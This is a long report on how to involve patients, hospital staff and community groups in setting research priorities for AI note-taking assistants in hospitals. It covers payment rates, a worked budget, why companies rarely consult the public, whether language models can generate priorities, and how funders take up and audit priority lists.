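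Methods restrict later choices in a similar way. Once a team has designed a trial to measure how many minutes the assistant saves, it has also settled how many people to recruit, what to ask them and when the trial ends. If a patient then asks about false entries in medical records, the team might add one question to a questionnaire. Measuring these errors properly would require new ethical approval, more money and perhaps another round of recruitment, so even sympathetic researchers will usually say no.

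The opposite worry is that patients can be involved too early. A junior researcher on AI-Multiply felt that the team sometimes involved people before it had worked out its own plans. The complaint is fair if a meeting has nothing to discuss, but the organiser can avoid this by bringing two or three possible datasets and explaining what could not be studied with each. AI-Multiply involved the public from the start, but the project was about existing health records, and that probably settled the argument over quality of life before anyone met.

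Between scheduled reviews, some events should bring the standing group together early. The steering group should agree on them at the start, so that nobody can delay a revision because it is inconvenient:

- The assistant starts doing a new job, such as sending referrals.
- A serious incident happens that no question on the list covers.
- A good study answers one of the top five questions.
- Most of the patients, or most of the staff, in the standing group ask for a revision.

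A routine software update should not be on this list, since suppliers may issue one every few weeks. The hospital could instead tell the standing group's coordinator about each update, and the coordinator could ask a researcher whether it affects any of the questions.

Constant revision would discourage doctoral students, whose projects take three years or more, from starting on questions that might be dropped at the next review. Revisions should therefore apply only to new grants. If an update makes an existing project pointless, the researchers will probably notice first, and the funder can let them move to another question on the list without reapplying.

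## Time, money and incentives to take part

Patients, nurses and managers give up a good deal of time to take part in a six-month exercise. The organiser's costs are easy to list: a coordinator, facilitators, translators, someone to sort the answers, and a room. Participants have costs too, but accounts rarely include them.

| What participants spend | Example from a hospital exercise | What the organiser can do |
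|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Three hours with the shortlist before the workshop | Pay for preparation as well as meetings |
| Meeting time | Six evening calls for the steering group | Hold fewer meetings, and pay for each one |
| Travel and care | A train fare, and someone to sit with an elderly parent | Buy tickets in advance and pay for the carer |
| Lost wages | A care worker gives up a shift | Offer several dates, and a fee close to a day's wage |
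| Emotional strain | A widow describes an error in her husband's notes | Let people stop at any point and keep the full fee |
| Repeated requests | A small charity gets its third invitation this year | Check what it has already told others, and pay for its staff |

Some people lose more income than others by taking part. A hospital manager attends during paid hours, while a self-employed patient at the same meeting may earn nothing that day.

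People can be glad to help and still be under emotional strain. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) studied people whom speech recognition serves badly. A note-taking assistant could easily have the same problem. Although the software had harmed them, 75.5% were willing to contribute voice recordings to improve it. They already had to repeat themselves and change how they spoke, and the paper argues that this further work deserves fair pay and a share in decisions. Because organisers could probably get such help without paying, they have good reason to budget for payment at the start.

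Repeated requests are hardest on small organisations. In *RelAItionship Building* (2025), an interview study of how AI projects recruit participants, one interviewee questioned whether community groups had the capacity to take part. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) interviewed people with a stake in AI systems and found that some saw taking part as a duty, but that it was frustrating and laborious.

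### Current payment rates

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public funder, publishes payment rates for public contributors. These are patients, carers and other members of the public who advise on research, as opposed to being studied by it. It raised the rates by 10% on 16 December 2025. According to UCLH BRC's *NIHR increases payment rates for public involvement in research*, a notice from a London hospital research centre, the full scale now runs from £13.80 to £495, and NIHR will review it every three years. Birmingham Public Involvement Hub's *Policy on Recognition Payment for Public Contributors* (2026) gives the rates that an agenda exercise is most likely to need:

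| Time | Payment | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | £13.75 | Commenting on less than a page |
| One hour | £27.50 | A discussion with little or no preparation |
| Two hours | £55.00 | A task with some preparation |
| Half a day | £82.50 | A larger task with preparation |
| Full day | £165.00 | A workshop |

The rise was overdue. Centre for Care's *Why we updated our co production payment rates and what it means* (2026) notes that NIHR had not updated its rates since 2009, and prices rose by far more than 10% over those 16 years.

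These payments cover people's time, skills and experience. Expenses are separate, and the Birmingham policy covers standard-class travel, overnight stays, meals and extra care for a child or relative. The *Honoraria and Expenses Policy* (2026) of HDR UK, a health data research institute, adds £5 to each payment for the costs of working from home, such as internet and printing. It also pays for preparation time, so a two-hour meeting with two hours of reading earns the half-day rate.

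HDR UK pays less per hour for long sessions than for short ones. It pays £165 for a full day of about eight hours, or about £20.60 an hour, compared with £27.50 for a one-hour meeting. An organiser who wants to reward people fairly for a demanding workshop might pay the one-hour rate for every hour.

The same fee can also be worth much less to a poorer participant. The Birmingham policy warns that payments count as earnings and may affect state benefits, and that recipients may need permission before doing paid work. Reimbursing expenses can take several weeks, which is awkward for someone who can't easily pay the train fare upfront. Birmingham can buy tickets in advance, while HDR UK does so only in exceptional cases.

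HDR UK does not pay people for time that another organisation already covers. That is sensible for a salaried manager, but it works for a nurse only if the hospital releases her from the ward and pays someone to replace her. If she takes part on her day off, she should get the same fee a patient gets.

### A worked budget

Suppose an organiser involves 32 people in setting a research agenda for note-taking assistants in hospitals. Half are patients and carers, and half are hospital staff, including managers.

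| Role | People | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering group: six two-hour online meetings, each with two hours of reading | 8 | 24 | 192 |
| Workshop: a one-hour online briefing, three hours of reading and an eight-hour day | 24 | 12 | 288 |
| **Total** | **32** | | **480** |

The first version of the budget covers only pay for the professionals who run the exercise and everyone's travel to the workshop. The second also pays the participants and the organisations that help recruit them. The £27.50 and £5 are published rates, and every other price is an assumption.

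| Item | Assumption | Pays only professionals | Pays everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 60 days at £250 | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| Facilitation | 10 days at £600 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Sorting answers and checking evidence | 25 days at £350 | £8,750 | £8,750 |
| Translation of the survey | 3,000 words into three languages at 12p a word | £1,080 | £1,080 |
| Interpreters | 20 hours at £40 | £800 | £800 |
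| Room and food | One day | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Travel | 24 people at £40 | £960 | £960 |
| Patients' and carers' time | 240 hours at £27.50 | £0 | £6,600 |
| Patients' and carers' home-working costs | 36 online sessions at £5 | £0 | £180 |
| Hospital staff's time | 240 hours at £35, paid to the hospital for replacement staff | £0 | £8,400 |
| Care for participants' relatives | 40 hours at £20 | £0 | £800 |
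| Two community organisations | 20 hours each at £100 | £0 | £4,000 |
| **Total** | | **£34,590** | **£54,570** |

Paying everyone adds about £20,000, or 58%, to the budget. Participants give 480 hours in both versions, so the cheaper budget leaves patients and the hospital to bear the cost of that time. It also probably favours people whose salaries cover their attendance.

Patients' and carers' fees are a fairly small part of the total, at 12% of the larger budget and about 7% of the heart partnership's listed costs. Using NIHR's half-day and full-day rates instead of the hourly one would reduce the fees from £6,600 to £4,950. Halving the size of the workshop would save only about £5,000, because the coordinator and the analyst cost the same either way. The first place to look for savings is therefore the professionals' paid days, which an organiser could perhaps reduce by reusing an existing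 survey or borrowing a coordinator from a hospital.

The budget leaves out taxes, university overheads and payment for people who answer the open survey. Paying 300 respondents the half-hour rate would add £4,125, and paying anonymous respondents could attract fake answers. A small prize draw might be a reasonable compromise.

Organisers should agree payment rates before applying for funding, because rates can rise partway through a project. After NIHR raised its rates, the University of York's *Research rate increase* advised projects to consider moving money from other non-staff costs to avoid cutting planned involvement.

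### What discouraged AI companies in 2022

The budget is tiny by the standards of an AI company, so money alone cannot explain why companies rarely consult the public. In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) looked for the reasons by interviewing nine people who worked at commercial AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three outside experts. They held the hour-long interviews by video between September 2022 and January 2023. They then labelled passages from the interviews with 56 codes, such as "profit motive" and "compensating participants", and grouped the codes into six themes.

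They found four main obstacles:

1. **Resource intensity.** Participation took time and money, and its value was hard to measure. One interviewee wanted to do more of it but thought that making language models truthful was a higher priority. Many staff had no experience of working with community groups.
2. **Atomisation.** Nobody knew whose job it was. Individuals ran separate projects, and overworked staff had no time to find colleagues who had tried the same thing.
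3. **Exploitation risk.** Interviewees worried about using people from marginalised groups to make a company look responsible. One recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.
4. **Misaligned incentives.** Companies had little reason to publish what they had learned. Their methods might be valuable intellectual property, and publicity could go badly. One interviewee said that five years of critical headlines had not affected share price or revenue.

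General-purpose AI made this harder. One interviewee described a public discussion of AI models in general that lacked focus and that the company did not find useful. Product teams got clearer feedback because they could ask about something specific. This is another reason to run an exercise on note-taking assistants rather than on AI as a whole.

The sample was small and unusual. Groves and colleagues sent 47 direct invitations and posted in two online groups, and many of the people they interviewed already had an interest in participation. Even so, most could describe few projects from their own experience. That suggests participation was rare, though some may have kept quiet about confidential work. (The interviewees received no payment, because they all had jobs.)

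These findings are dated, because the interviews began before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both since tried forms of public input. The closest thing to an update is a 2025 survey by Kallina and colleagues, though few of its 130 AI practitioners are likely to work at the leading laboratories. Of these practitioners, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% involved the public in developing it. For affected people who did not use the system, the figures were 32% and 11%.

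Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group when they expected to affect it, and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence for the public, because 4% of 130 is only about five people. The interviews are more informative. Eight of the ten interviewees described possible conflicts between commercial interests and what stakeholders might say, and one had felt pressure to "get the answers that we want". Two of the obstacles from 2022, exploitation and poor incentives, evidently remained.

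### What would persuade each party to take part

A hospital that takes part could gain software its staff can use safely, but it may fear creating written proof that it knew about a fault. Partnership on AI describes a similar fear among product teams, who lose "plausible deniability" once consultation has revealed a possible harm. The organiser can reduce the risk by having an independent person collect the accounts and publishing only the resulting questions. There is some evidence that deployers accept such terms, since Changi General Hospital joined Singapore's testing pilot on the understanding that its results would stay confidential. This does not show how much a hospital would still hold back. No promise of confidentiality can cancel a legal duty to report serious harm, and the organiser should explain this before anyone describes an incident.

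Researchers build careers on publications, and recruiting patients takes time they could spend writing papers. An interviewee in *RelAItionship Building* suggested that technical researchers who want to do good might achieve more by working on open-source software. That may be true for someone with no interest in working with the public, but it means other people choose the research questions. Some teams split the work, with one group dealing with the community and another building the system. This saves researchers time, but nobody with technical knowledge may hear the community's complaints directly.

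A funder could pay for this time before a full grant begins. Health researchers interviewed for HEXI's *Researchers' experiences of patient & public involvement* said it was hard to fund involvement while they were preparing an application, and some used small grants from a local NIHR service. This shows that researchers will use such money, but not that it improves their questions. Publications can also encourage people to take part. AI-Multiply's researchers, for example, invited two public members to co-write papers. If the exercise can produce a journal article, a junior researcher risks much less by joining.

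Developers have product plans to protect, and Partnership on AI lists leaks, bad publicity and release delays among their risks. They should worry less about helping to set a research agenda than about product testing, because participants can discuss software already on sale and the organiser can ask for technical explanations without asking about upcoming releases. OpenAI's involvement in the Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 exercise shows that a developer will attend when the commitment is small, but not that one will share unpublished test results.

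Stronger commitments may depend on legal requirements. In Kallina and colleagues' survey, 28% of practitioners involved people partly to meet legal requirements, and this group ranked that as their second most important reason. The team therefore proposes requiring companies to report how they agreed a system's purpose with affected communities. Nobody has tested whether this would work, and an interviewee in Groves and colleagues' study expected companies to look for ways around such rules. A company could, for example, hold one meeting and file a report about it. Two other interviewees suggested learning from American regulation of medical devices, which they said requires patient involvement.

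Community organisations have the most to lose from a bad exercise. A patient charity that lends its name may find that the organiser ignores its advice but keeps its logo on the report. Paying the charity for its staff's time, as one interviewee in *RelAItionship Building* recommended, covers that cost but does not protect its reputation. For that, the charity needs a written right to withdraw its name and to publish its disagreements alongside the final list. These rights would cost little to grant, but there is no good evidence yet on how often organisations would use them.

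*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* proposes giving contributors credits when their work has lasting value, such as when a test they suggested detects that a new version of a system is worse. This would reward a nurse whose complaint led to a test that kept catching errors for years. But it would favour contributions that are easy to measure, and the paper warns that payment schemes can lead to gaming, coercion and inequity. A flat fee is safer for most agenda-setting exercises because it does not depend on what people say.

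Flat fees have problems too. François and colleagues point to research on blood donation in which offering money reduced participation, because many donors acted from moral values. They consider incentives for different communities an open research question. In *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study of people who review disturbing material for AI companies, workers wanted more pay for the emotional burden, while task designers worried about their budgets and about higher pay pressuring people who need the money into the work.

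An organiser can address both concerns by letting people decline the fee and by paying in full anyone who leaves because a discussion upsets them. The second rule needs to be explicit, since ordinary policies may not include it. HDR UK, for example, pays people when it cancels an event at short notice, but warns that someone who withdraws may lose the payment.

### Using AI tools to cut the cost

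An organiser could avoid most of these costs by asking a language model for the priorities. *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises* (Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan, 2025) considers this option, noting that conventional exercises are expensive, have difficulty reaching some groups and often have little effect, while a tool like ChatGPT can produce a ranked list in seconds.

In a conventional agenda-setting exercise, others can check how the organiser chose participants, collected questions and ranked them. If the organiser uses a language model instead, it does all three at once, and nobody can see exactly how. The model draws on a huge amount of text, but people who have never written about a problem online have no direct part in the answer. People who would have taken part also lose the chance to discuss the questions, so they may feel less committed to the result.

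Garry and colleagues therefore recommend using AI alongside people, mainly to add questions to the long list before a survey or to suggest priorities for particular groups during the analysis. They would consider using AI alone only where several conventional exercises have recently taken place and stakeholders are already closely involved, and AI safety is far from meeting those conditions.

Early comparisons found that models and experts chose broadly similar topics. Rudan and Sheikh describe the first published one, in which ChatGPT and a panel of global health experts set priorities for pandemic preparedness. Rudan helped run that comparison, so his enthusiasm for the method is not independent. *WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine* (Ahn, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a later exercise for the World Health Organization, which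 compared a ranking by 34 experts with lists from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The topics overlapped to a similar degree but differed in how specific they were. The experts' second priority was to study how herbal remedies interact with older patients' medicines. ChatGPT's first was "Evidence Generation for Safety and Efficacy", which gives a researcher little idea of what to study.

The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the models. The experts had to suggest ideas aimed at specific gaps in knowledge and then score 157 of them against five criteria, while each model received a one-sentence request for ten priorities. Current models would probably give more specific answers with the same instructions. But the experts were all specialists in traditional medicine, so even a perfect match with their priorities would not have shown that a model could predict what patients want.

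The choice of tool can also change the agenda. Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2026), in *Exploring variation in research priorities generated by AI tools*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Perplexity for the 20 greatest priorities in treating cancer, COVID-19, HIV and Alzheimer's disease. They took the top ten from each list and used software to find the closest match in every other tool's top 20. A score of 1 would mean that two priorities had practically the same meaning. Average scores ranged from 0.66 (Perplexity's priorities matched to DeepSeek's list) to 0.77 (Gemini's matched to Claude's).

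Gemini's answers were the most typical, and DeepSeek and Perplexity differed most from each other:

| Disease | A priority with no close match in Perplexity's list | A priority with no close match in DeepSeek's list |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Protecting and repairing connections between brain cells | Support for caregivers and families |
| HIV | Stronger and longer-lasting antibodies | Combining HIV care with other health services |
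| COVID-19 | Antibodies that work against new variants | Preparing health systems for future waves |

The difference remained when Garry and colleagues repeated the request three weeks later and when they reworded it. An organiser who prefers technical research could therefore get a technical agenda by choosing DeepSeek, and the result would look impartial.

The software may have exaggerated some differences, though. It found no close match in DeepSeek's list for Perplexity's priority of understanding what causes Alzheimer's disease, even though DeepSeek listed research on inflammation and blood vessels in the brain. That may partly reflect how general the wording was. Garry and colleagues did not judge whether any of the priorities were good, so their advice to choose Gemini when using only one tool means that its answers were typical, not that they were better. Newer models have replaced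 the versions they tested in July 2025, so an organiser would need to repeat the test.

In AI safety, researchers and developers wrote most of the existing agendas, so a model asked for priorities would draw mainly on their views and might well return the same list that a joint exercise is supposed to check. Developers also make the models, and a hospital would be right to ask why a company's product should help decide which of that company's faults researchers study.

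Even a perfect prediction of patients' choices would not be consent, just as a surgeon who correctly guesses that a patient would accept an operation still has to ask. Patients who take part in a priority-setting exercise can change their minds after hearing from a nurse, refuse to let researchers use their recordings, or complain when a funder breaks its promise. A list generated by a model gives them no way to do any of these things, and a funder should not describe it as their priorities.

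AI can save money without replacing anyone. In the worked budget, if AI halved the time spent sorting answers and checking evidence, the organiser would save £4,375, about two thirds of the cost of paying all the patients and carers. A model could also translate drafts for a fluent speaker to correct, or look for questions the survey missed. The organiser should label any question that came from a model, so participants know that nobody has yet said they care about it.

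## Getting the priorities funded and checking whether they changed research

A top ten list of priorities does not come with funding. Someone has to turn each broad topic into a question that a study could answer, find a funder whose remit covers it, persuade that funder to invite proposals, and tell the participants what happened. The James Lind Alliance has a detailed procedure for producing the list and a much less detailed one for these later steps. By then the steering group is often tired and has spent its budget.

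### What happened after 25 health partnerships

Kristina Staley, Sally Crowe and colleagues studied this stage in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (2020). In spring 2019 they interviewed 20 people by telephone who between them were familiar with 25 partnerships. Thirteen had led a partnership, three were patients who had attended a workshop, three were researchers who had worked with a partnership's top ten priorities, and one managed grants for a public funder.

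Having an organisation that kept promoting the priorities helped a lot. One interviewee had led partnerships on both eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection. Eczema had a charity behind it, but cellulitis did not, and its list of priorities lost momentum. Planning early also helped. Diabetes UK, which led the type 2 diabetes partnership, brought in outside organisations at the start, aiming for joint funding calls at the end.

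Some partnerships had funders on the steering group or at the workshop, or borrowed their offices, but at best this began a relationship. Working closely with funders after publishing the priorities seemed to achieve more. Even then, funders told Staley and colleagues that a priority list was one influence among many, alongside their remit, budget and reviewers' opinions.

The interviews also suggest that researchers mostly used a top ten to strengthen the case for a study they already wanted to do. Nobody reported a researcher changing plans to take up a priority, or dropping a topic because it was missing from a list. With only three researchers in the sample, this doesn't prove it never happens. But in *More than a Top 10*, their summary for people running partnerships, Staley and Crowe (2019) warn that funders may also use the priorities to legitimise existing plans. Crowe helped to set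 up the Alliance, so she had no obvious reason to criticise it.

The partnership on Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks, did worst. Doctors and patients disagree about the origin and treatment of its chronic form. The patient organisation in charge could not recruit any clinical researchers to the steering group, and its leader sensed that some people thought the exercise should not be happening. Seven years later, no UK research had addressed any of the priorities, although there had been some interest in other countries.

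An AI agenda could easily fail in the same way if the researchers needed for the work do not regard patients' and nurses' questions as safety research. An organiser could ask a few sceptical researchers at the start what would persuade them that a question deserved study. If they refuse to take part, the organiser should start looking for funders and researchers in other fields before the list is final.

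### From a broad topic to a question someone will fund

Staley and colleagues describe three steps for turning a priority into research: finding out which questions about the topic remain unanswered, writing a focused question, and designing a project to answer it. Many partnerships held workshops with researchers for this purpose. Several workshops included clinicians, but few included patients or carers, and some priorities were misunderstood. One priority was to find out how parenting styles affect the treatment of young people with mental health problems. Funders thought it was about parents with mental health problems, a topic researchers had already studied at length.

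In another case, a funder wrote a call without speaking to anyone from the partnership. It was so poorly worded that nobody could write a proposal for it, and the money went unspent. A third call was for a survey of what the health service did to manage continence problems in disabled children. Parents working with one team of applicants pointed out that this would miss everything families did for themselves. The team said so in its application and won the grant, and two of the parents became co-investigators.

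Matching questions with funders can be just as hard, because a good question may fall outside every funder's remit. Crowe (2015), in *Learning from JLA Evaluations*, describes a disagreement about this at a symposium on the Alliance's first decade. Some participants wanted partnerships to produce what researchers and funders could use, and others wanted funders to adapt to the partnerships. An organiser can avoid part of this disagreement by approaching several kinds of funder. The matches below for the hospital note-taking assistant are guesses.

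| Question | Most likely funder | What that funder would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| How can developers make the assistant invent fewer symptoms? | An AI safety fund | A method that works on more than one company's model |
| How many notes must a hospital check to notice a decline? | A public funder of health research | A study in several hospitals |
| Do doctors who sign forty drafts a day still read them? | A public funder of health research | A way of measuring reading that doctors will accept |
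| How can patients remove a false entry that other systems have copied? | A patient charity, or a funder of legal research | A partner with authority over the records |

The last question is the most likely to be left unfunded, since it involves software, law and hospital administration. Two funders could share it. Parkinson's UK, the end-of-life charity Marie Curie and others ran a joint funding call on incontinence, which had appeared in several of their top-ten lists. To make such overlaps easier to find, Crocker and colleagues sorted priorities from 51 partnerships into 89 themes and subthemes and built a free tool for searching them.

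### A themed call from start to finish

A themed call is a funder's invitation for proposals on a named topic. In June 2026 Marie Curie (2026) opened one on care close to home, offering up to £150,000 per project. It based the call on a list of 24 priorities from a partnership it had led. The call's key question was priority 21, on the best ways to provide end-of-life care in the community. Marie Curie also cited priorities 3, 5, 6 and 9.

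Several features of Marie Curie's funding call would suit a call for AI safety research. Applicants can look up the original survey answers behind each priority, which makes the priorities harder to misread. People with experience of the problem help to choose the shortlist, and each full application must include someone with that experience as an equal partner. Marie Curie also offers up to £500 to teams that have no other money for consulting people while they write the proposal, which pays for about 18 hours at the public funder's rate of £27.50 an hour.

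Marie Curie's choice of question number 21 shows how much discretion a funder keeps. The charity selects themes that fit its mission and current health policy as well as the list, and this time it left out care homes, which it plans to cover in other ways. That is reasonable given its limited money, but a participant who had argued for the top-ranked question, on dementia, might wonder what purpose the ranking served.

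It is also slow. Participants ranked the questions in November 2024, and applicants will hear the result in March 2027, 28 months later. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which would mean nearly eight doublings in that time. A funder of AI research should therefore set the money aside before the workshop and draft the call while the organiser checks the evidence, so that only the topics need to be filled in.

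Themed calls can also attract too few good proposals. Staley and colleagues heard of several such calls, apparently because researchers lacked the skills or the interest. Some charities responded by bringing researchers together first. The MS Society, for example, worked with research groups on a plan for a clinical trial, which an American charity eventually funded. AI safety may well have the same problem, since researchers who are good at testing models may never have run a study on a hospital ward.

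Reviewers can also defeat the purpose of a funding call. *How can we improve priority-setting for investments in health research?*, a case study of tuberculosis, points out that academics usually score the proposals, so they may favour studies that fill gaps in knowledge over studies that people could use. Including nurses and patients on the review panel helps only if their scores count towards the funding decision.

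### The UK health funder's rolling call

NIHR runs a rolling call for studies that address any priority from any James Lind Alliance partnership, as long as the study fits the NIHR programme the researchers apply to. Fuse's *Funding opportunities* page still listed the call in July 2026.

NIHR's *Research for Patient Benefit* (2025) describes a funding call from a programme that pays for research close to the daily practice of health service staff. NIHR particularly welcomed proposals on the priorities for digital technology in mental health care, and listed artificial intelligence among the relevant technologies. Applicants could ask for up to £500,000 over at most three years, and had to apply through a health service provider in England. The call opened in March 2025, with decisions due a year later.

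So a public funder has already invited research on AI by citing a list that patients and clinicians helped to write. The invitation came seven years after that partnership began, which is a very long wait for a question about software. Still, the organiser of a hospital exercise has a practical reason to run it as an official James Lind Alliance partnership, even if a home-made version might be faster, because the official partnership's priorities would qualify for the call.

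The funder's remit still shapes the research. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)* reproduces a version of the call from NIHR's Health Technology Assessment programme, which selected four more of the end-of-life priorities. One is about what helps or hinders care at home. Nearly all the suggested topics are evaluations of interventions, such as training for staff and carers. A team that wanted to spend a year studying what goes wrong with care at home might have to apply elsewhere for funding.

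The James Lind Alliance call is likely to be competitive. NICE, the body that appraises treatments, reports that NIHR's separate rolling call for research gaps identified by NICE has drawn 80 applications and led to 16 studies worth £29 million. If the success rate is similar, four in five applications to the James Lind Alliance call will not be funded.

### Where an AI safety fund gets its topics

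AI safety funders can choose topics without any joint exercise. The question about invented symptoms would suit a fund like the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. But that project has closed to applications, so an organiser cannot count on a suitable fund being open when the list is ready.

A list of topics on a funder's website does not show who chose them. For any AI safety fund, whether a government, a group of companies or a philanthropist pays for it, Marie Curie's call suggests what to look for:

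- **Source.** The call names the exercise behind each topic and gives the number of the priority, so that anyone can trace it back.
- **Reviewers.** Deployers and affected people score proposals, and the funder says how much their scores count.
- **Access.** The grant pays for the time of hospital staff and patients, without which only laboratory studies are affordable.
- **Omissions.** The funder says which priorities it passed over and why.

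A funding call with none of these features could still pay for excellent research, but it would be wrong to describe it as following a joint agenda.

### What audits have found

An audit compares a list of priorities with the grants that funders made. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed recent one, *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance…*. They took 452 studies, together worth nearly £113 million, that 30 UK funders had supported between January 2020 and July 2025, and matched each to one or more of a partnership's 23 priorities.

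| Priority and its rank | Studies | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Effective and kinder treatments (1) | 365 | £94.2 million |
| Causes and prevention (2) | 73 | £16.6 million |
| Psychological, practical and financial support (3) | 8 | £0.7 million |
| Relapse (5) | 44 | £9.6 million |
| A better experience of being in hospital (6) | 0 | £0 |
| Emotional support for children and families (11) | 3 | £0.4 million |

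Five of the 23 priorities received no funding, including the experience of being in hospital, which children had put first in their own workshop. Some of their requests, such as better food and internet, may be more a matter for hospital managers than for researchers, but that hardly explains why there were no studies at all.

The audit also shows that a single percentage can mislead. All 452 studies matched at least one priority, so 100% of the research could be said to address the list, but the first priority is so broad that almost any laboratory work on a cancer drug counts towards it. The funding counted under each priority adds up to about £140 million, more than the funders spent, because a study with two aims counts in full under both. Anyone auditing an AI agenda should report every question separately, and the list should not include a question as broad as "make AI safer for patients".

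Another 17 funders declined to take part or never replied, and the audit left out grants for research infrastructure. One researcher did the matching, and a second checked a fifth of the studies and agreed on 88% of those.

Asking funders whether they follow the priorities cannot replace an audit. Before this audit, Bish and colleagues' partnership met with 16 funding organisations, and what the funders thought they were funding largely matched what they thought they should fund.

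*Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* (Hudson, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2026) revisits all 83 questions from a partnership that reported in 2015. By 2023, systematic reviews had fully answered none of them and partly answered 20. The top priority from 2015, care outside working hours, had received £1.6 million in 11 grants. It came ninth in the new ranking, which produced the list behind Marie Curie's call.

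The fall from first to ninth may not reflect progress, because the method of ranking can move a question further than that. In the second survey for the new list, 626 people put pain relief first, but the 20 people at the final workshop put it 22nd out of 24. Slow progress also doesn't show that funders ignored the list, because research on end-of-life care had very little money to begin with, at 0.23% of UK health research funding in 2022.

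The record is much better in children's emergency medicine, where researchers have addressed most of the 2015 priorities. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, those studies also helped to change national guidelines. But the research network had written the list without involving families and used it to plan its own studies, so it didn't need to persuade outsiders to take up the priorities. When an audit finds that most priorities were addressed, the reason may simply be that researchers listed work they already planned to do.

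### Why funding after a list does not prove that the list caused it

Suppose that two years after a priority-setting exercise on AI, funders have paid for six of its top ten questions. The exercise may have persuaded them, but other explanations are possible. The researchers may have already planned the studies and cited the list to impress reviewers. A scandal about false medical notes may have made the subject popular. Some applicants may have made an old idea fit a broadly worded priority, a practice that worried several of Staley and colleagues' interviewees.

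The childhood cancer audit cannot separate these explanations. It starts in the year the partnership launched its first survey, so some of the grants came before the priorities were ranked. Counting publications has the same weakness. *Setting Global Research Priorities in Pediatric and Adolescent HIV* describes an earlier group that reviewed papers published since its exercise and could not clearly attribute them to its priorities.

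A comparison would help. The easiest is with the questions that narrowly missed the top ten, because they went through the same process and concern the same subject. The auditor measures each group's share of new projects before and after publication:

> Estimated effect = (rise in the top ten's share) − (rise in the next ten's share)

Say the top ten's share rises from 4% to 12%, while the next ten's rises from 4% to 8%. The estimated effect is 8 − 4 = 4 percentage points, so about half the increase would probably have happened anyway. (These figures are invented.)

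The estimated effect will be too small if funders read the whole list, because the next ten benefit too, and too large if funders move money from the next ten to the top ten. The top ten may also have attracted more interest because they were better questions. With only a few dozen projects, chance can also affect the result. Whoever classifies the projects should not know which questions made the top ten, or they may favor those questions.

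A lottery would give stronger evidence. If a panel cannot rank twelve questions against one another and there is money for only six, the funder could choose six at random and later compare the funded questions with the unfunded ones. This has almost no downside, since six questions would have gone unfunded anyway, but participants should agree to it before they start ranking.

Auditors can also ask successful applicants for the earliest dated outline of their study. An outline that predates the exercise suggests that the list did not prompt the idea, though the list may still have helped the study get funded.

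Some older evidence suggests that how funders choose topics affects which research gets funded. Crowe and colleagues describe a comparison of British trials funded between 1980 and 2002. Funders that mostly waited for researchers' proposals supported mainly drug trials, and mainly for cancer and heart disease. Government health departments, which chose priorities and then invited proposals, funded trials of many more kinds of treatment and illness. But those departments also ran a whole health service, so they might have funded a wider range of research under any system. The comparison supports commissioning research on chosen topics, but it does not test whether patients should choose them.

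### How to judge an exercise

Synnot, Tong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluation of the Cochrane Consumers and Communication Group's systematic review priority-setting project* that organisers rarely evaluate these exercises. Four records would give an outsider most of what they need to evaluate an AI exercise.

| Record | What it should contain | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Log of contributions | Each suggestion, who made it, and what changed as a result | Organisers may log only the suggestions they accepted |
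| Share of priorities funded after two years | The same count for the two years before the exercise | Broad questions match almost anything |
| Participants' ratings | Scores and comments, including from people who left | People are polite, and early ratings come before any results |
| Reasons for rejection | One published reason for each priority a funder declined | "Outside our remit" can hide a lack of interest |

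The log is worth starting on the first day, and AI-Multiply's is a good model. Organisers can use it to detect unfairness as well as to track influence. According to Crowe, Rosamund Snow and Joanna Crocker reviewed the answers sent to a partnership on type 1 diabetes and found that it had been more likely to rule contributions from patients and carers out of scope than those from professionals. An organiser who logs every exclusion by group could notice such a difference in time to correct it.

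The end-of-life partnership shows what a useful entry might look like. An advisory group of 20 people, most of them bereaved relatives, pressed the organisers to promote all 24 priorities rather than just the top ten, partly because pain relief had dropped so far down the list. The organisers agreed, and a year later Marie Curie based its funding call on priority 21. The charity might have chosen the same theme anyway, since priorities 3 and 9 cover similar topics, but without a record of the group's request, nobody would think to ask whether it had influenced the choice.

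The funded share needs a baseline from the same source. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* found that 17.4% of published studies on kidney disease addressed patients' top ten priorities, compared with 22.5% of registered trials and 21.4% of studies supported by major funders. An auditor who used journals before a priority-setting exercise and a trials registry afterwards could therefore report a rise of about five percentage points when nothing had changed. Funders can make the count easier by asking researchers on the application form which priority they address, as some charities do, though someone should check the claim.

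A two-year audit is also early. It would miss the first grants from Marie Curie's call, which will come just over two years after it published the list. At two years, the auditor should count open calls and pending applications separately from grants, then check again at five years to see whether anyone has answered the questions. For questions about a particular version of the software, the first check should come after six months.

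Participants should give ratings twice, once after the workshop and again when they know what the funders did. Many will not know unless someone tells them. Staley and colleagues interviewed three patients, two of whom had found it hard to get information about progress. It was unclear whether the Alliance, the partnership, the researchers or the funders should supply it. The tinnitus partnership, by contrast, published an update for its members after five years. Staley and Crowe advise settling at the start who owns the list, who is responsible for what happens next and who pays for the work. In the hospital budget, five days of the coordinator's time each year would cost £1,250.

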